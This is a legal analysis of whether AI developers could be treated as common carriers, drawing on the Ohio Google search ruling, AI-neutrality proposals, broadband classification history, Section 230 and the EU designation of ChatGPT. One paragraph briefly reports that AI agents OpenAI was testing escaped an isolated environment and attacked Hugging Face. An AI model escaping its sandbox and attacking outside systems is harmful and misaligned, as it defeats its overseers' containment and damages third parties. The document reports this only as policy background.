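Schuck also found that Google did not serve the public indifferently. Ohio had argued that Google returned a page to anyone who typed a query, but Schuck replied that Google openly tells people it differentiates in what it delivers. They disagreed partly about whom Google serves, since it lets almost anyone search but is very selective about which websites it shows. Because Schuck had ruled against Ohio on both parts of the test, he did not need to consider the First Amendment.

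Three appeal judges agreed with him on 8 June 2026, five years after Yost filed the case. Judge Andrew King wrote, "Traditional common carriers do not create the cargo they transport." He distinguished the user's query from the page Google returns. Even if Google had a duty to pass on the query faithfully, Ohio was complaining about the page, which Google had made itself.

King also pointed out that there was no price to regulate. Courts in carrier cases traditionally ask whether a rate is reasonable, but Google charges searchers nothing and earns its money from advertising. A duty of equal treatment would therefore have to control the content and order of search results.

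As for Google's size, the judges held that *Munn* explains why a legislature may regulate a business but does not allow a court to skip the two-part test when no statute exists.

The judges also declined to stretch that test because Congress and the FCC have long treated "information services", including search engines, separately from telephone-style carriers. The FCC has, however, moved broadband between the two categories more than once. The judges added that ranking results involves editorial judgment, so an order about ranking would "trigger" First Amendment scrutiny. King left open the possibility of narrower legislation on transparency or proven harms. *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the First Amendment passage as a warning to legislatures too, since a statute that dictated rankings would face the same objection.

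A state appeals court decided this case under Ohio common law, so courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. It is still the most detailed answer any court has given to the argument that a dominant information service is a common carrier.

### The same reasons applied to AI

The Ohio judges did not rule on AI models, so their reasons can extend to developers only by analogy. The result depends on whether the developer is answering a member of the public or selling access to a business.

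A chatbot's answer is less like carriage than a page of search results is, because the page consists largely of links to other people's work, while a chatbot usually writes new sentences. An internet provider delivers the chatbot's answer to the user, just as it delivers Google's results page.

The point about price is only slightly weaker for chatbots. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. A court could check whether two subscribers were paying the same for the same plan, but an equal price would not help someone who sued over a biased or unhelpful answer, because their complaint would be about the answer's content.

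The speech question is harder because courts must first decide whether a model's output is anyone's speech. If it is the developer's speech, an order to make a chatbot politically balanced would closely resemble what the *Moody* majority condemned. If no person chose the words, Barrett's question about AI moderation applies more strongly.

Paid access through an API is a better candidate. Developers publish prices, usually per unit of text, so the Ohio court's objection about free services doesn't apply. A regulator could also compare what two software companies pay and how quickly they get their replies.

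Its objection about cargo remains, because a model takes in a business's text and returns different text, much as a mill takes in grain and returns flour. A court applying Ohio's test would probably reject common-carrier status for that reason. A legislature could still impose a duty to serve, because that duty has never been limited to transport. It also applied to innkeepers, and *Munn* listed millers and bakers among the trades whose charges governments had long regulated.

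It is also uncertain whether developers offer the API to all customers indifferently. Small customers can often sign up on standard terms, but large ones may negotiate their own contracts, and developers restrict what anyone may do with a model. Under the 1976 ruling on mobile radio, a developer looks less like a common carrier the more it negotiates with customers individually.

The free-speech objection is also weaker for a rule about who may buy access, at what price and at what speed. The majority in *Moody* cited an earlier ruling that law schools had to admit military recruiters, because hosting job interviews does not express a view. It also distinguished a rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, which the Court had upheld because it was meant to keep local broadcasting alive, not to change the balance of opinions. A rule to protect competition among AI applications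 would have a similar purpose.

A developer could respond that an equal-access rule would force it to write material for customers whose messages it rejects. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court protected a website designer on roughly that ground. The argument would be much stronger against a rule that required the model to produce particular content than against one that only banned slower service for competitors.

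The result of the market-power test is less clear. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI* cites estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic had 40% of API revenue, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Their combined 88% is about the share of Ohio searches that Google had alone. OpenAI had about half the market at the end of 2023, so the lead can change quickly. No price agreement among AI developers like the one in *Munn* has come to light.

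### Proposals for equal access to models

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) is the most developed American proposal. It starts with the case of Windsurf, a company whose AI coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. In the spring of 2025, Windsurf had about $100 million in annualised revenue, and the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for $3 billion. Within a month of those reports, Anthropic told Windsurf that the company would lose direct access to some Claude models within five days.

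Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf, and Windsurf later offered Claude again, but some of its users had already left. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that a developer with this power can cripple a customer that becomes a competitor.

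Their sample statute borrows from the Communications Act of 1934, which governs telephone companies. It would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access to new versions. The developer's own applications would count as customers, so Anthropic could not give Claude Code faster service than it gives a rival product. Developers would have to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. They could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. They could still offer different service tiers.

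The proposed test would cover anyone who offers a foundation model in interstate or foreign commerce. It relies on neither of the traditional tests, so a developer could not escape by choosing its customers, and the government would not have to prove market dominance. But the sample text sets no minimum size, and it defines a foundation model so loosely that an AI spam filter might qualify. A legislature that wanted to reach only frontier developers would need a narrower definition.

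Ramzanali made the case again with Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026). They call for nondiscrimination rules from Congress or the states. They note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans several kinds of favouritism by large platforms, but that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

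Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026. Its title resembles the Vanderbilt proposal, but according to Tech Policy Press, Warner wants independent AI agents that can act for users and serve as a counterweight to the big online platforms, for example by finding better deals. His concern is mainly what agents can access, whereas Ramzanali and Rajan are concerned with who can buy a model.

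On the day Warner introduced the bill, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Warner cited the incident when he presented the bill. Any duty to admit agents would have to let a platform exclude agents like these.

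### When a carrier may refuse

Frontier developers refuse service by training models to decline certain requests, closing the accounts of customers they suspect of misuse, and sometimes offering a powerful model only to selected organisations. An exception for "reasonable" discrimination would permit some of these refusals more easily than others.

Uniform refusals are the easiest to reconcile with a duty to serve everyone equally. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen no matter who asks, every customer gets the same service. The developer has limited what it sells, much as a bus company does when it runs no night buses. Only a stricter duty to fulfil every lawful request would forbid such refusals, and it would give all customers something like the "all lawful uses" terms that the Pentagon has demanded for itself.

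Screening customers can also be reasonable. A developer might answer detailed questions about viruses for a verified laboratory but not for an anonymous account. The two customers are not similarly situated, provided the check is relevant to the danger and any laboratory can apply. Carrier law could improve screening, because a developer would have to apply the same criteria to a small university as to a large drug company. But the developer could not publish all of its criteria, since explaining in detail how it detects misuse would help people evade detection.

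Restricted releases are harder to justify by pointing to differences between customers. Suppose a model is unusually good at finding security flaws, and its developer offers it first to fifty companies so that they can repair their software before attackers get similar tools. The restriction works partly because the group is small, so an excluded company may be almost identical to one that was included. A regulator could allow such a release for a limited time and require the developer to choose companies by a neutral criterion, such as how many people depend on each company's software. The regulator would have reason to be suspicious if the fifty were mostly the developer's investors and best customers.

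Cases like Windsurf are difficult because a refusal can have several motives. Ramzanali and Rajan are right that a traditional carrier could not turn away a customer for joining a competitor. But a rival AI developer, unlike a railway's rival, can copy the service by using it, because it can train its own model on the answers. Limiting that copying could be reasonable even if cutting off all access was not. An agency would have to decide which motive drove the refusal, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

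A developer may need to close an attacker's account or withdraw a dangerous model before a hearing can be held, but a start-up wrongly denied access could fail while waiting for one. One compromise would let developers cut off access immediately but require them to justify the decision soon afterwards. The agency could then look for patterns, such as safety bans that fell mostly on competitors.

The sample statute does not settle whether a developer may refuse to serve someone who misuses its model. Ramzanali and Rajan say they want an exception for misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but their text provides that nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this relieves the developer of a duty to prevent misuse but does not give it a right to refuse the person responsible. A court might well find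 such a refusal reasonable anyway, but a developer would be safer with an explicit right.

American railway law shows how narrow a general reasonableness exception can be. In 2009 Union Pacific tried to avoid carrying chlorine, which is poisonous if inhaled, from Utah to customers in Texas and Louisiana. It argued that those customers could buy chlorine from nearer suppliers and that the trains would pass through large cities. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, held that Union Pacific had to quote a rate. Federal agencies had already written safety rules for these shipments, and the railway could not refuse a lawful cargo because it judged the cargo too dangerous.

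AI has no comparable federal rules on which requests and customers are too dangerous to serve, beyond measures such as sanctions and export controls. Without such rules, judges or a competition agency enforcing a strict duty to serve would have to decide in each refusal case how much danger a developer must accept.

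## Broadband: a technology that kept changing category

Between 2015 and 2025, US regulators and courts put broadband internet access into the common carrier category twice and took it out twice. The service changed much less, so the effect of changing the category alone is unusually easy to see. Most of the argument was about net neutrality, the principle that a company selling internet access should not block, slow down or favour particular websites and services.

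### From telegraph messages to data processing

When Congress subsidised a telegraph line to the Pacific in 1860, it required the operator to send messages impartially and in the order they arrived. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, describes this requirement in Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024). Telephone companies later had common-carrier duties too, and the Communications Act of 1934 put the FCC in charge of enforcing them.

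By the 1960s businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers. The FCC held a series of proceedings, called the Computer Inquiries, to decide whether a company that processed data over those lines was in the telephone business. At first it tried to classify mixed services by whether communication or computing was the main part, but new services kept appearing that didn't clearly fit either category.

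In 1980 the FCC adopted a simpler distinction in a decision known as Computer II. Basic service moved a customer's information from one place to another, as a telephone call does. Enhanced service did anything more than that, even just letting customers look up stored information. The FCC regulated basic service as common carriage and did not regulate enhanced service. A company could sell both, but adding an answering service did not exempt its ordinary calls from carrier duties.

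Enhanced services also benefited from the rules for basic service, because telephone companies had to carry their traffic without discriminating. When people began dialling into the internet in the 1990s, an internet provider did not have to become a carrier itself, and telephone companies could not refuse calls from the provider's customers.

### The two categories of the 1996 Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 wrote the FCC's distinction into the statute under new names. A telecommunications service, offered to the public for a fee, sends information of the user's choosing to places the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for working with information via telecommunications, such as by generating, storing, transforming or retrieving it. In *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* (2025), the Sixth Circuit summarized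 the difference as whether the service manipulates data, which only an information service does.

A company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier for that service. Besides the usual duties on rates and equal treatment, it must let other carriers connect to its network and pay into a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service where it would otherwise cost too much. Carrier status also brings benefits, such as federal rules on access to utility poles. The FCC has far less power over an information service and may not treat its provider as a carrier. Congress created no category in between, but it let the FCC waive carrier duties it considered unnecessary, a power called forbearance.

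These definitions suited the industry of the time, when most internet providers did not own the lines their customers dialled in on. In 1998 the FCC described internet access as an information service and classified DSL, a faster connection over telephone wires, as a telecommunications service. None of the companies that commented on the DSL ruling disagreed, because one company usually supplied the line and another the internet access.

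### Eight decisions in 23 years

Cable companies upset this arrangement by selling the line and the internet access as one product. The FCC and the courts then had to put the combined product in one category or the other.

| Year | Decision | Category | Providers' federal duties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC ruling on cable internet | Information service | No carrier duties for cable internet |
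| 2005 | *Brand X* | Information service | No change for cable; the FCC soon freed DSL too |
| 2010 | FCC order | Information service | Disclosure; no blocking or unreasonable discrimination |
| 2014 | *Verizon v. FCC* | Information service | Disclosure only |
| 2015 | FCC order | Telecommunications service | No blocking, slowing or paid fast lanes; just and reasonable conduct |
| 2017 | FCC repeal | Information service | Disclosure only |
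| 2024 | FCC order | Telecommunications service | The 2015 rules again, but a court suspended them |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit decision | Information service | Disclosure only |

Brand X, a small internet provider in California, wanted cable companies to be classified as carriers so that it could sell internet access over their lines. It lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). The case depended on what a cable company was "offering". The majority thought it reasonable to say that a company offers what the customer sees as the finished product, in this case internet access. In dissent, Justice Scalia compared the cable company to a pizzeria that delivers, according to LexPlug's case summary, *National Cable & Telecomms. Ass'n v. Brand X Internet Servs*. He thought a company that supplied the path to the internet was plainly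 offering telecommunications as well.

The FCC then tried to impose some carrier duties on broadband providers without classifying them as common carriers. In 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop slowing BitTorrent, a file-sharing system people used to get video. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in 2010 that the FCC had not identified any statute that allowed this. The FCC responded with general rules but still classified broadband as an information service. In *Verizon v. FCC*, the D.C. Circuit (2014) struck down the rules' bans on blocking and discrimination because they treated providers as common carriers, which the statute forbade as long as the FCC classified them as something else.

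The court left in place the duty to disclose how a provider manages its traffic. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2014) explains that nobody had challenged disclosure as a carrier duty, and that the court could separate it from the other rules. This suggests that a reporting rule for AI developers may not require them to be in any particular legal category, while a duty to serve everyone may.

Under Wheeler, the FCC voted three to two in February 2015 to classify broadband providers as common carriers. It used forbearance to exempt them from price control and many other carrier duties. This shows that a legal category need not bring all its traditional duties if the statute allows an agency to remove some.

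After President Trump took office in 2017, a new majority at the FCC reversed the decision. The FCC restored it under President Biden in April 2024. The Sixth Circuit suspended the new rules before they took effect and set them aside on 2 January 2025.

### How the courts stopped deferring

In its 2015 and 2017 orders, the FCC interpreted the same words in opposite ways, and the D.C. Circuit upheld both orders. The court could do so because *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. In *Brand X*, the Supreme Court had found "offering" ambiguous and said that the FCC could change its position if it justified the change. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that these two precedents were the legal basis for the FCC's reversals.

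In June 2024, two months after the FCC's latest order, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Sixth Circuit therefore had to choose between the two readings, rather than ask only whether the FCC's was reasonable.

The court based its choice on the word "capability", which it interpreted using dictionaries from the 1990s. The judges reasoned that a broadband provider need not store films to offer an information service, because it gives customers the ability to retrieve them from Netflix. The FCC objected that a telephone company would then offer an information service too, since a caller can get information from whoever answers. The judges replied that the statute meant information recorded in some form, not thoughts in a person's head, and that a telephone company merely transmits what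 the speaker creates. The distinction is narrow, because a broadband provider also transmits films that somebody else created.

The Sixth Circuit did not treat *Brand X* as settling the matter. *Loper Bright* had preserved earlier court decisions upholding particular agency actions, and the Sixth Circuit took this to protect the FCC's 2002 ruling on cable but not to bind judges reviewing a new order 22 years later.

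The FCC would have had a much better chance under *Chevron*, since the D.C. Circuit had upheld its very similar 2015 order, but it might still have lost. When the Sixth Circuit suspended the rules in August 2024, it said that classifying broadband was probably a "major question", meaning a decision so economically and politically important that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make it. The final decision did not address this question because the judges thought the statute's wording was enough to decide the case.

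### AI developers under the same definitions

A frontier model is very unlikely to be a telecommunications service, because it does not pass on a customer's text unchanged. It generates and transforms information, which are among the activities in the definition of an information service. Even the FCC's 2024 order, which took a broad view of who was a carrier, listed "machine learning capabilities" among the information services that websites provide. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia also called AI "a classic information service" in the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025).

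Harold Feld, of the open-internet group Public Knowledge, doubts that AI is even an information service. In *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, he argues that an information service must reach people "via telecommunications", but the Sixth Circuit has now ruled that broadband is itself an information service, so AI delivered over broadband would not qualify. He accepts that this would exclude every other internet application too. The argument probably goes too far, because the court thought a broadband service could use telecommunications without being a telecommunications service. On either view, the FCC could not make an AI developer a common carrier without a new statute.

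The Trump administration has wanted the FCC to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025 the FCC asked whether state AI laws might effectively prohibit telecommunications services, which would let the agency override those laws under the Communications Act. That December, an executive order directed the FCC to consider a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop, a news site covering federal technology policy.

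The broadband cases are a serious obstacle to this plan. When the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2017 repeal, it refused to let the FCC also ban state net neutrality laws, because an agency cannot stop states from regulating a service that it has no power to regulate itself. The attorneys general rely on that ruling. The cable industry still disputes how far it goes, and Law360's *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs* reports that a cable group told the FCC the agency could stop states from regulating broadband prices.

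A light federal category may therefore leave a company facing many state rules. After broadband providers escaped the 2015 order, California passed a law much like it, and they sued to block that law and lost. AI developers could face the same outcome unless Congress overrides the states. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year had come from an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute.

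*Loper Bright* also applies to other federal agencies. An agency that wanted to place frontier developers in a category Congress wrote decades ago would have to persuade a court that this was the best reading of the statute. Its expertise might still help. Davis Wright Tremaine's *6th Circuit Invalidates FCC's 2024 Network Neutrality Order* (2025) notes that an agency's interpretation can persuade a court through thorough reasoning and consistency over time. The FCC had weakened its position by changing its interpretation, and an agency applying an old statute to AI would be weakened by having no long-standing interpretation to cite.

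The end of *Chevron* deference makes it harder for an agency to move a technology out of a legal category as well as into one. Under *Chevron*, an agency could later correct a bad classification of a new technology. Now, once a court has declared the best reading of a statute, the agency may be stuck with it until Congress acts or a higher court disagrees. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* predicts more conflicts between appeals courts, so an AI developer's status could also remain unsettled until the Supreme Court takes a case. Congress can avoid much of this by explicitly authorizing an agency to update a definition, such as a compute threshold for frontier models, which may need changing every year or two.

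### Investment and service

Broadband providers argued that carrier status would discourage them from building networks. Free Press, a group that supported the 2015 rules, tested this by adding up the capital spending that publicly traded providers reported to shareholders. According to Wheeler, the total rose while the rules were in force and fell after the repeal. He admits that such totals are an imprecise guide to cause and effect. A company may spend more because it is halfway through upgrading its network, whatever the FCC does.

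Wheeler also points to California, where providers have complied with the state's net neutrality law since losing their challenge to it. He says they have been unable to show the harm they predicted to their revenue, profits or construction. One state is a limited test, though, because a national company may not plan its spending state by state.

The companies' statements to investors suggest that the effect on investment was small. In December 2014, two months before the FCC's vote, Verizon's chief financial officer told a Wall Street conference that "this does not influence the way we invest". Comcast's chief financial officer said two years later that the fear of carrier status had been worse than the reality. These remarks deserve more weight than the industry's advertising because executives can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But they come from large companies, and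 a small rural provider might have found the rules more costly.

The evidence on service quality is narrower. Wheeler cites a 2019 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of Massachusetts, who found that wireless carriers slowed selected video services "all the time, 24/7", even when their networks weren't overloaded. This is evidence that carriers treated services differently, but it doesn't by itself show that the 2015 rules would have changed their behavior.

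This evidence is not enough to reliably estimate how carrier status would affect AI investment. The 2015 order did not control prices, and the regulated companies already had networks and paying customers. A rule that limited what an AI developer could earn from its next model might have a much larger effect.

### What the 1996 Act teaches about AI

Wheeler thinks Congress was right in 1996 to concentrate on market power without trying to predict the technology. In Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026), he describes how the Telecommunications Act let local telephone, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets and told the FCC to deal with chokepoints where an established company could keep competitors out. The FCC took more than 100 actions to carry this out.

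He proposes that the government regulate AI in two steps. It would first require fair access to chips, cloud computing and models, with protections for safety and national security. It would then supervise AI's effects through safety tests, audits, consumer protection and antitrust cases. He argues that the second step depends on the first because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test.

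That last argument conflates access for inspectors with access for customers. An inspector can examine a model that isn't for sale, just as a nuclear inspector can enter a plant that is closed to the public. Equal access for customers would help competition, but regulators can start supervising safety without it. Wheeler's own history also gives reason for caution about the benefit to competition. He concedes that "scale won", as cable companies merged and much of the old AT&T recombined despite the Act.

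The opposing lesson is that the internet grew because the government mostly left it alone. Congress declared that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation" in the part of the 1996 Act that limits websites' liability for users' posts. The Sixth Circuit thought it would be strange for the same Congress to have put internet providers under carrier rules. One of its judges noted that broadband had been outside the carrier category for all but three of the previous 28 years. *Court Sets Aside FCC's New Title II Order* (2025), from the Free State Foundation, a free-market think tank, welcomed the decision as a straightforward reading of the Act.

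Broadband grew enormously in those years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an online industry needs carrier regulation to succeed. But the early internet ran on telephone lines whose owners were common carriers. Regulation was light for internet companies and strict for the lines they used, so the growth of the 1990s does not show which kind of regulation mattered more. The same combination for AI would resemble Narechania and Sitaraman's plan, with equal access to the cloud and few rules for applications.

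In *Is Uber a Common Carrier?*, Werbach warns against stopping at equal access to a network, which does not guarantee a fair market among the services that run on it. Uber does not own the mobile networks it uses, but it is the network that connects its drivers and passengers.

Although Congress had tried to avoid making predictions, the 1996 definitions also assumed that one company would supply the line and another the internet access. They worked well until cable companies sold both together. A law that gave separate duties to AI developers and to the businesses that use their models could run into the same problem. Wheeler expects developers to move further into applications as competition cuts their profits on models. If a company sold a model and an application as a single product, regulators would again argue over what it was offering.

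## Online platforms: responsibility for what others create

The broadband cases depended on whether a company changed the information it delivered, while platform law depends on who created that information. The main American rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, was part of the same 1996 Act and mostly protects online services from lawsuits over their users' posts. The European Union protects services less and gives the largest ones extra duties, which will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027.

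### Host or creator

Section 230 grew out of two lawsuits against early online services. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled for CompuServe because it did not review what appeared on its forums. Four years later a state judge in New York treated Prodigy as the publisher of a post that accused a brokerage firm of fraud, because Prodigy removed some offensive posts. A company could therefore become liable by trying to moderate. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty.

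The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that the statute protects an "interactive computer service" from liability as the "publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided. The term covers almost any website or app that many people can use, probably including a chatbot's. The statute does not protect an "information content provider", which it defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information (Justia, *2017 US Code*, 2017). A company can be both, as when a newspaper's website is the content provider for its articles but only the host of its readers' comments.

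Most hosts alter or arrange the posts they carry, for example by formatting or ranking them, so courts needed a way to decide when a host counts as an author. The usual test is whether the company materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied this test to Roommates.com in 2008. The site required people looking for a room to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them with landlords. The court held that Roommates.com had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content, but it still protected the site from liability for what users wrote in a blank box for extra comments.

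Section 230 defines who qualifies for its protection but has almost none of the other parts of a legal category. No agency supervises the services it protects. In the official text from GovInfo, their only obligation is to tell customers that parental control tools are available.

### A quotation, a summary and an invention

*Generative AI and Section 230*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), places AI output on a spectrum. Under this view, Section 230 protects the company at one end, where the harmful content came from a user, but not at the other, where the company materially contributed to the content.

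Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a local roofer is honest, and it quotes a customer's review saying that the roofer took a deposit and never came back. If the accusation is false, the customer invented it, and the developer is in much the same position as a search engine that displays an extract. The model chose which review to quote, but courts have generally protected automated selection. This assumes the quotation is real, because a model that makes up a quotation has written the words itself.

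The chatbot might instead summarise the review as "customers say he keeps deposits and disappears", which turns one customer into several. Under the material-contribution test, a faithful summary has a reasonable claim to protection, since the reviewer supplied the falsehood, but a summary that adds to the accusation does not. Developers can point out that the statute's protected services include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", but even a protected service is liable for content it helped develop.

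A ruling from July 2025 suggests that judges may be strict about summaries. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a lawsuit against LiveRamp, a data company that sold dossiers on individuals. The judge treated LiveRamp as the content provider of the dossiers because it was at least partly responsible for creating them. An AI summary of ten web pages is similar because the facts come from elsewhere but the company's system puts them together.

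A Munich court reached a comparable conclusion about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. On 28 May 2026 it barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The judges called the overview "a self-contained statement", as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal. The ruling has no authority in the United States, and Germany has no Section 230, but the judges' view that a summary is a new statement would matter under the American test too.

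In the third answer, the chatbot says that a court convicted the roofer of fraud in 2019, but no such case exists, so there is no other author to blame. In *Wolf River v. Google*, a Minnesota solar company is suing over an AI Overview that wrongly said the state's attorney general had sued the company. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* expects developers to argue that a model only "remixes" what other people wrote, but says this defense should fail if the plaintiff can prove that the accusation did not exist anywhere before the chatbot made it.

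A developer could also blame the user, who may have steered the model towards the false statement. Goldman, a law professor, has described the model and the user as co-creators, according to Reason. But the statute does not protect anyone responsible for the content "in part", so sharing authorship with a user would not usually shield the developer.

### Judges and lawmakers on generative AI

Cox has said that Section 230, which he co-wrote, does not cover chatbots. He told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that a protected service "must not have contributed to the creation or development of the content", as quoted in Magzter's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing that year, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. Neither remark binds a court, and the justices decided that case without interpreting Section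 230.

The most relevant ruling so far, in *Bouck v. Meta*, is about advertisements. Investors lost money on Chinese penny stocks that scammers had promoted on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message into several ads with AI-generated text and images. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the wording, though inspired by the scammers, was "still the creation of Meta". Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call this unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit.

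On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a very similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads but did not allege that Meta had helped write them. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 would cover a model's output only when it repeats existing material. A chatbot that answers a short question contributes more of the wording than a tool that polishes an advertiser's draft, so this reading would leave developers with little protection.

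*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though. At that stage Seeborg had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed their case for another reason. A federal statute bars many state-law suits over false statements that led people to buy shares, and the investors' suit fell under it because they argued that Meta helped make the statements.

AI developers have had little reason to seek a clearer ruling on Section 230. Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, did not use Section 230 as a defence when a family sued it over a teenager's suicide, according to a lawyer interviewed by Fortune (2025). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* explains that a developer that can win on other grounds would be unwise to risk losing the Section 230 defence for the whole industry. Plaintiffs avoid the issue too, often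 by suing over a defective product.

Some lawyers still think the protection should extend to AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* relies on court decisions that protected services when they recommended users' posts, much as an editor chooses where to place a story. These decisions help a developer whose model retrieves and ranks web pages, but they help less when the model writes the answer, because in each case someone other than the service had written the post.

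The two roles can be hard to separate on X, the social network where users ask the chatbot Grok whether viral videos are real. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) examines this overlap. Section 230 probably protects X when it hosts a fake video, but Grok's reply that the video is genuine looks like the company's own statement. Women are also suing Grok's developer over sexual deepfakes that Grok generated of them. A judge let that case continue in California, but the ruling was procedural and did not decide who was responsible for the images (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

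A company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to wait longer to benefit from it. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's rejection of its defence. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and expensive cases first. Large AI developers could afford this more easily than a small forum could.

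Congress could settle the question by statute. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230's protection, and a pending bill would end Section 230 altogether after two years. A 2026 resolution in the California Assembly supports the pending bill. Repeal might change little for a chatbot that already lacks protection, but it would matter more to websites where people upload open-weight models, since those sites can now argue that somebody else provided the files.

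### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sorts online services by what they do with other people's information. Some only transmit it, some store temporary copies to speed up delivery, and hosts store it for their users. An online platform is a host that also spreads users' material to the public, as a social network does. A host is not liable for illegal material it does not know about, but it must act quickly once it finds out. In the United States, Section 230 usually protects a host even after someone complains.

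The DSA treats online search engines separately. It also adds a top tier for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Services publish their own user counts, and the European Commission then designates those over the line. The designated services must follow additional rules:

| Subject | Rule for very large services |
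|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks |
| Mitigation | Reasonable measures against the risks identified |
| Audit | An independent audit every year, at the company's expense |
| Data access | Data for approved researchers who study these risks |
| Advertising | A public archive of the ads shown |
| Supervisory fee | Up to 0.05% of worldwide annual net income |
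| Fines | Up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue |

The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, users' health and children. Several of these rules require companies to act before harm occurs, but a company does not need a licence and writes the first assessment itself. The fee is small, and a company with no profit may owe nothing.

Fines give the rules more force. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for keeping a deficient ad archive and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

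### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer questions by searching the web. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot in the Act's top tier. No other chatbot was among the 28 services designated by then.

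OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. It had reported about 120 million the previous October, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with the Irish media regulator, because OpenAI's European business is in Ireland.

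ChatGPT's designation as a search engine fits the DSA's definition better than it fits how people use ChatGPT. A search engine must let users search "in principle, all websites", which ChatGPT can do, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare it with Snapchat's designation, which was based on its social network and not on its private messages.

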